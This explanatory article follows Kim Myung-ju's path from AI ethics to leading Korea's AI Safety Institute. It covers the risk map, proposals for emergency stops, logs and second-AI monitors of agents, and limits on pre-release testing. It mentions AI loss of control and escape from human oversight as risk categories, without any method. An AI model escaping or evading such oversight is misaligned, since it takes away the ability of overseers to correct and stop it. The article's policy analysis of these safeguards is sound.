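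The argument about a common basis is sound. Choi Woo-seok's argument is weaker because it depends on being able to tell whether people follow the principles. The ministry has promised self-checklists, worked examples and teaching materials, but announced the principles before any of these were ready.

Companies care more about the text than the industry official suggested. At the seminar, Kakao's head of AI safety, Kim Kyung-hoon, objected to a provision on disclosing training data because legislators had not settled that question and he worried that an ethics principle could influence their decision. Financial News' *AI Ethics Announcement* (2026), an editorial sympathetic to industry, reports a wider fear that the principles could become detailed regulation, while civil society groups wanted clearer procedures for objections and remedies. The final version still calls for suppliers to disclose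 the source and use of copyrighted material in training, but only in the explanatory notes, which state that they add no new obligations.

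## What Kim carried into AI safety, 2024 to 2026

The science ministry appointed Kim director of Korea AISI on 12 November 2024 for a three-year term, and the institute opened fifteen days later in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*, a January 2025 interview with Kim, traces the institute to a promise President Yoon Suk Yeol made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The ministry chose a director known for ethics rather than for testing AI models. MLex's *South Korea appoints AI ethics expert to head AI Safety Institute* (2024) summarises the ministry's statement, which presented Kim as a professor with expertise in ethical and trustworthy AI.

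The institute is slightly older than its legal basis, the AI Basic Act, to which Kim contributed significantly, according to Korea AISI's biography. Article 12 allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute but does not require it. The article defines AI safety as protection of people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks, together with a basis for trust in an AI society. It gives the institute six tasks:

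- defining and analysing risks
- research on safety policy
- research on evaluation criteria and methods
- work on safety technology and standards
- international cooperation
- support for making AI systems safe under Article 32 of the Act

None of these is a power to license or ban a model.

This definition of safety is broad because it mentions trust. In *AI 안전의 개념과 범위* ("Definition and Scope of AI Safety"), Yoo, Noh and Cho, two of whom work at Korea AISI, complained that people used safety, ethics, trustworthiness and robustness almost interchangeably. They asked whether safety was purely technical or also included companies' ethical duties. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy*, which lists the institute's work, includes research on AI ethics and literacy. Kim's move from ethics to safety was therefore a smaller change than it appears from the job titles.

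### Kim's slides of 2025

In late 2025 Kim spoke about safer AI and digital citizenship at the Global HR Forum, a conference in Seoul. Kim's slides link changes in AI ethics to three kinds of system. Systems that judge people or things raised questions about whether AI is safe and treats people fairly, whether people can accept its decisions, and who is responsible for accidents. Generative AI added worries about plagiarism, telling its output from the real thing, and losing cultural diversity. General-purpose AI raises a single question, whether people will be able to control it later.

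Controllability in PACT was mostly about malfunctions and users' choice, whereas the question on the slide is about future systems that people may be unable to control at all. Kim had already raised this possibility in 2017. The meaning of transparency changed more, since on the slide it seems to belong with the problem of recognising AI-generated content, which the 2018 definition did not cover.

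Kim also divides AI risks into three groups: faulty AI, misuse, and risks to society as a whole. The next slide summarises the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, an assessment by experts from many countries, which uses the same three groups. Its malfunction risks include bias and loss of control, its malicious use risks include cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction, and its systemic risks include effects on jobs, concentrated markets and threats to privacy.

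The last slides are closer to Kim's older work. Kim quotes the German jurist Georg Jellinek, who called law "the minimum of ethics", and describes ethics as preventive, broad and based on conscience, whereas law is specific and comes after the fact. Because people cannot easily reverse a new digital technology once it has spread, Kim calls for "ethical imagination". Kim made a similar argument in 2017, using examples from films. But the contrast between ethics and law is too simple, since an earlier slide shows that the EU's AI Act bans some uses outright and requires checks on others before sale.

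### The AI risk map

The clearest trace of PACT in Kim's safety work is on a slide headed "Korean-style AI risk map". Before showing it, Kim goes through several foreign classifications of AI risk, including one from the US standards agency NIST and one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which the map credits. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks. One MIT taxonomy sorts the risks by how, when and why they occur, and another sorts them by subject into seven domains.

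Korea AISI's map takes the form of a morphological chart, a method from engineering that describes a thing by choosing one value on each of several dimensions. One half is for causes and prevention, the other for consequences and response. The slide consists of labels without an explanation, but they fit three dimensions in each half:

| Causes and prevention | Consequences and response |
|---|---|
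| **Actor:** a person in general, a malicious person, AI as a tool, or AI acting autonomously | **Harm:** to the body, the mind, rights or finances |
| **Stage:** design, development, distribution or use | **Ministry in charge:** by field, such as defence, health or industry |
| **Weak point:** in the policy, social, technical or industrial environment | **Principle:** publicness, accountability, controllability, transparency or robustness |

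Suppose an AI system that manages a company's files deletes its customer records by mistake. On this reading, the cause is autonomous AI at the stage of use, with a weakness in the technical environment. The consequence is a financial loss in a field the industry ministry oversees, and the main principle at stake is controllability. The government can use the cause to see where it could have prevented the loss, and the consequence to see who should respond. With four options on each dimension, there are 64 possible combinations for the cause alone.

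The five principles are the four from PACT, in the same order, plus robustness, meaning that a system keeps working properly despite errors or attacks. The map's other four principles very probably came from PACT, although the slide does not credit it. Publicness is rare as a principle outside Korea, and the principles probably did not come from MIT's taxonomies, which classify risks by cause and subject.

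The map, however, uses them to classify harm and, unlike PACT, assigns nobody any duties under them.

Korea AISI and its partners have described the map without mentioning the principles. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank that worked with Korea AISI on the map, writes in *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025) that the map organises risks by "causes, stages, and actors", which covers most of the first half. IST expected Korea AISI to release the map soon. Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026), a report on a workshop about chemical, biological and nuclear threats, describes the map as a way to identify and structure new risks in support of national security. It is unclear whether the finished map still includes the five principles, or whether Korea AISI has published it.

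### What Kim asked for in 2026

By 2026, Kim's main examples were AI agents, which run programs and use outside services to complete a task. Kim does not appear to have compared these later views with PACT, so the parallels below are only resemblances.

Of the PACT principles, controllability most closely matches Kim's later work on AI safety. At a seminar on military AI on 2 September, Kim argued that people must keep the ability to stop an AI system or reduce its powers, even when they can no longer check each decision. According to ZDNet Korea's *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "국방 AI, 자율성 커질수록 '멈출 장치' 필요"* (2026), Kim wanted engineers to include an emergency stop from the start, one that works from outside the weapon. Under PACT, developers were likewise supposed to build in technical controls.

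In November, Kim applied the same idea to ordinary agents in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026), an interview with the same news site, ZDNet Korea. Kim said users should decide beforehand what an agent may see and do. They should also separate mistakes that are easy to fix from actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting important files or spending money, and a person should approve the latter. Because people cannot watch every step, Kim also wants a second AI system to monitor the agent.

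The seminar had raised the problem that a commander with little time may accept whatever the system recommends, so Kim wanted people to have a real ability to refuse. Someone who approves an agent's requests all day could fall into the same habit. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions should help, because it keeps the requests few enough to read.

**Accountability** for an accident depends on finding out what happened, and PACT's guidelines did not explain how to do that. Kim now recommends keeping logs. A military system should record the information it received and the decisions it made, much as an aircraft records flight data. An agent's log should show whether the user gave a bad instruction or the AI misjudged a good one. Kim also wants procedures for obtaining this information when an accident abroad harms people in Korea. Logs can establish the cause, but somebody still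 has to decide who pays. PACT's guidelines did at least tell suppliers to set rules for compensation.

**Transparency** has moved further from PACT, which was meant to inform users and citizens. Kim's recent proposals give more information to investigators and evaluators. In the January 2025 interview, Kim said the institute would keep its evaluation results confidential, though slides from later that year show some results as public and others as private. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to allow tests, but it does little for a user who wants to know whether a product is safe.

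**Publicness** remains mainly as a concern with fairness. At a lecture on 9 September, Kim discussed a British grading model that gave private school pupils higher marks than state school pupils, and the worry that AI might mark essay questions in Korea's university entrance exam. *"몇 명 죽여야 뉴스 나와?"…AI가 답했다, 커지는 'AI 안전' 경고* (연, 2026) reports that Kim called safety the central part of a duty to leave the next generation a good place to live. This bears a very general resemblance to the older principle that all humanity should share in the benefits of technology.

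In the November interview, Kim went beyond PACT in one respect, warning that people who do not use AI can be harmed by tasks that others give it. Speaking on the day of the entrance exam, Kim gave the example of a candidate who cheats with AI glasses and puts honest candidates at a disadvantage. The idea likely comes from the AI Basic Act's category of affected persons, which Kim's 2025 slides already included.

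### The international explanation

Most of these positions are also common among people who work on AI safety in other countries. Anyone running such an institute would probably want human control, records and outside checks, even without a background in PACT. The emergency stop also had a basis in Korean law, since ZDNet Korea reports that the AI Basic Act provides for one.

The best evidence for an international source is the match between Kim's three groups of risks and those in the International AI Safety Report. The institute later published an official translation of that report in March 2026, with some Korean examples added, according to Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026). In May, Kim said that a Korean edition of the next report was in preparation and that 26 Korean cases had already been placed in its framework, according to KDI's *'2026 International AI Safety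 Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026). These editions are weaker evidence of Kim's own thinking than the slides, because a translation follows the original, whereas Kim was free to choose any scheme for the slides.

Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* states that it defines risks "based on global discussions", and its examples are AI that helps to make chemical or biological weapons and AI that escapes human oversight. In late 2025, Kim told MLex that leading safety institutes were paying more attention to malicious use and less to hypothetical threats from the models themselves.

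The international explanation accounts for the main risks and most of the remedies, but not for why publicness appears on the risk map or why the map uses all four PACT principles in order.

### Testing before release

The biggest addition to Kim's earlier work is testing AI before people use it. PACT called for suppliers to arrange safety checks but created no outside body to carry them out. By November 2026, according to Kim, Korea AISI had evaluated models in the government's programme to develop Korean foundation models. It had also taken part in assessments before Kakao and the National Assembly deployed AI, and had studied agent safety with a research body in Singapore.

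Kim thinks that asking a model fixed questions is no longer enough. An evaluator has to watch an agent use several tools to complete a task in a virtual environment. For cyberattacks, this means testing whether the agent can find a weakness, enter a system and reach its goal, rather than giving it separate security puzzles. Such tests take longer and need more computing power. Korea also has reason to run its own tests, because the same model can get different safety results in Korean and English. Kim wants other countries to accept Korean results so that companies do not have to repeat similar tests.

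All this depends on access to models before their release, which Kim calls a major unsolved task. Companies do not give the institute access just because it wants to test a model, so Kim wants to secure access through diplomacy and new rules. ZDNet Korea reported in October that Britain's institute already receives new models from global companies before release. Korea AISI signed an agreement with OpenAI in 2026, but the terms DigitalToday describes cover sharing evaluation methods and benchmarks, not early access to models.

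Even with access, the institute would only advise. Kim told ZDNet Korea that it provides evidence and does not approve or stop releases. Companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict a dangerous function. This fits the institute's promise to help Korean companies compete, a role Kim often describes with the word "sherpa". But a company that expects a bad result has little reason to let the institute test its model.

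The institute also plans to open an online portal where people can report harm from AI and get information or a referral to the responsible agency. The portal could open as early as the beginning of 2027. A group of 80 volunteers began reporting errors and risks in November 2026. Under PACT, users were supposed to share information about faults and side effects, but the guidelines provided no channel for doing so.

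More ambitiously, Kim also wants Korea to inspect the most important American and Chinese AI systems. The two countries are unlikely to let each other do this, so they may one day need a third. In ZDNet Korea's *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (23 September 2026), Kim said that Korea would volunteer, and raised the possibility of an international regime similar to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He had told British officials in August that Korea would actively join a shared system of evaluation. But he called the third-country role a hope for now, and said that Korea first needed its own advanced AI and better evaluation skills.

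### Six evaluators

Five days later, Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's science committee, released figures from the ministry and the institute that showed a gap between these plans and the institute's resources. ZDNet Korea's *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (2026) reports that the evaluation office had seven staff, six who did the technical testing and one who worked on law and standards. The testers had five servers, two of them rented, with the graphics processors that run large AI models. Lee's office said this was too little to test the largest models properly.

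The institute has more researchers than these six, since about thirty attended the January workshop with American experts. But it is still much smaller than Britain's, which has more than a hundred technical staff. The British institute's 2026 budget was about 121.6 billion won, nearly fourteen times Korea AISI's 8.9 billion. Korea's shortage came in a year for which Kim had expected sharply higher funding to expand testing.

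Lee also blamed the institute's structure. Korea AISI belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body, and Lee wanted to amend the AI Basic Act to give AISI legal independence and control over its own budget and hiring.

In his comments to ZDNet Korea, Kim did not dispute the figures. He said Britain was furthest ahead in evaluation and Korea was building its skills to catch up. The article includes no reply from the ministry. In November, Kim said the institute could not do every safety evaluation itself and specialised private companies should do part of the work. He had also asked the government to pay for a test facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share.
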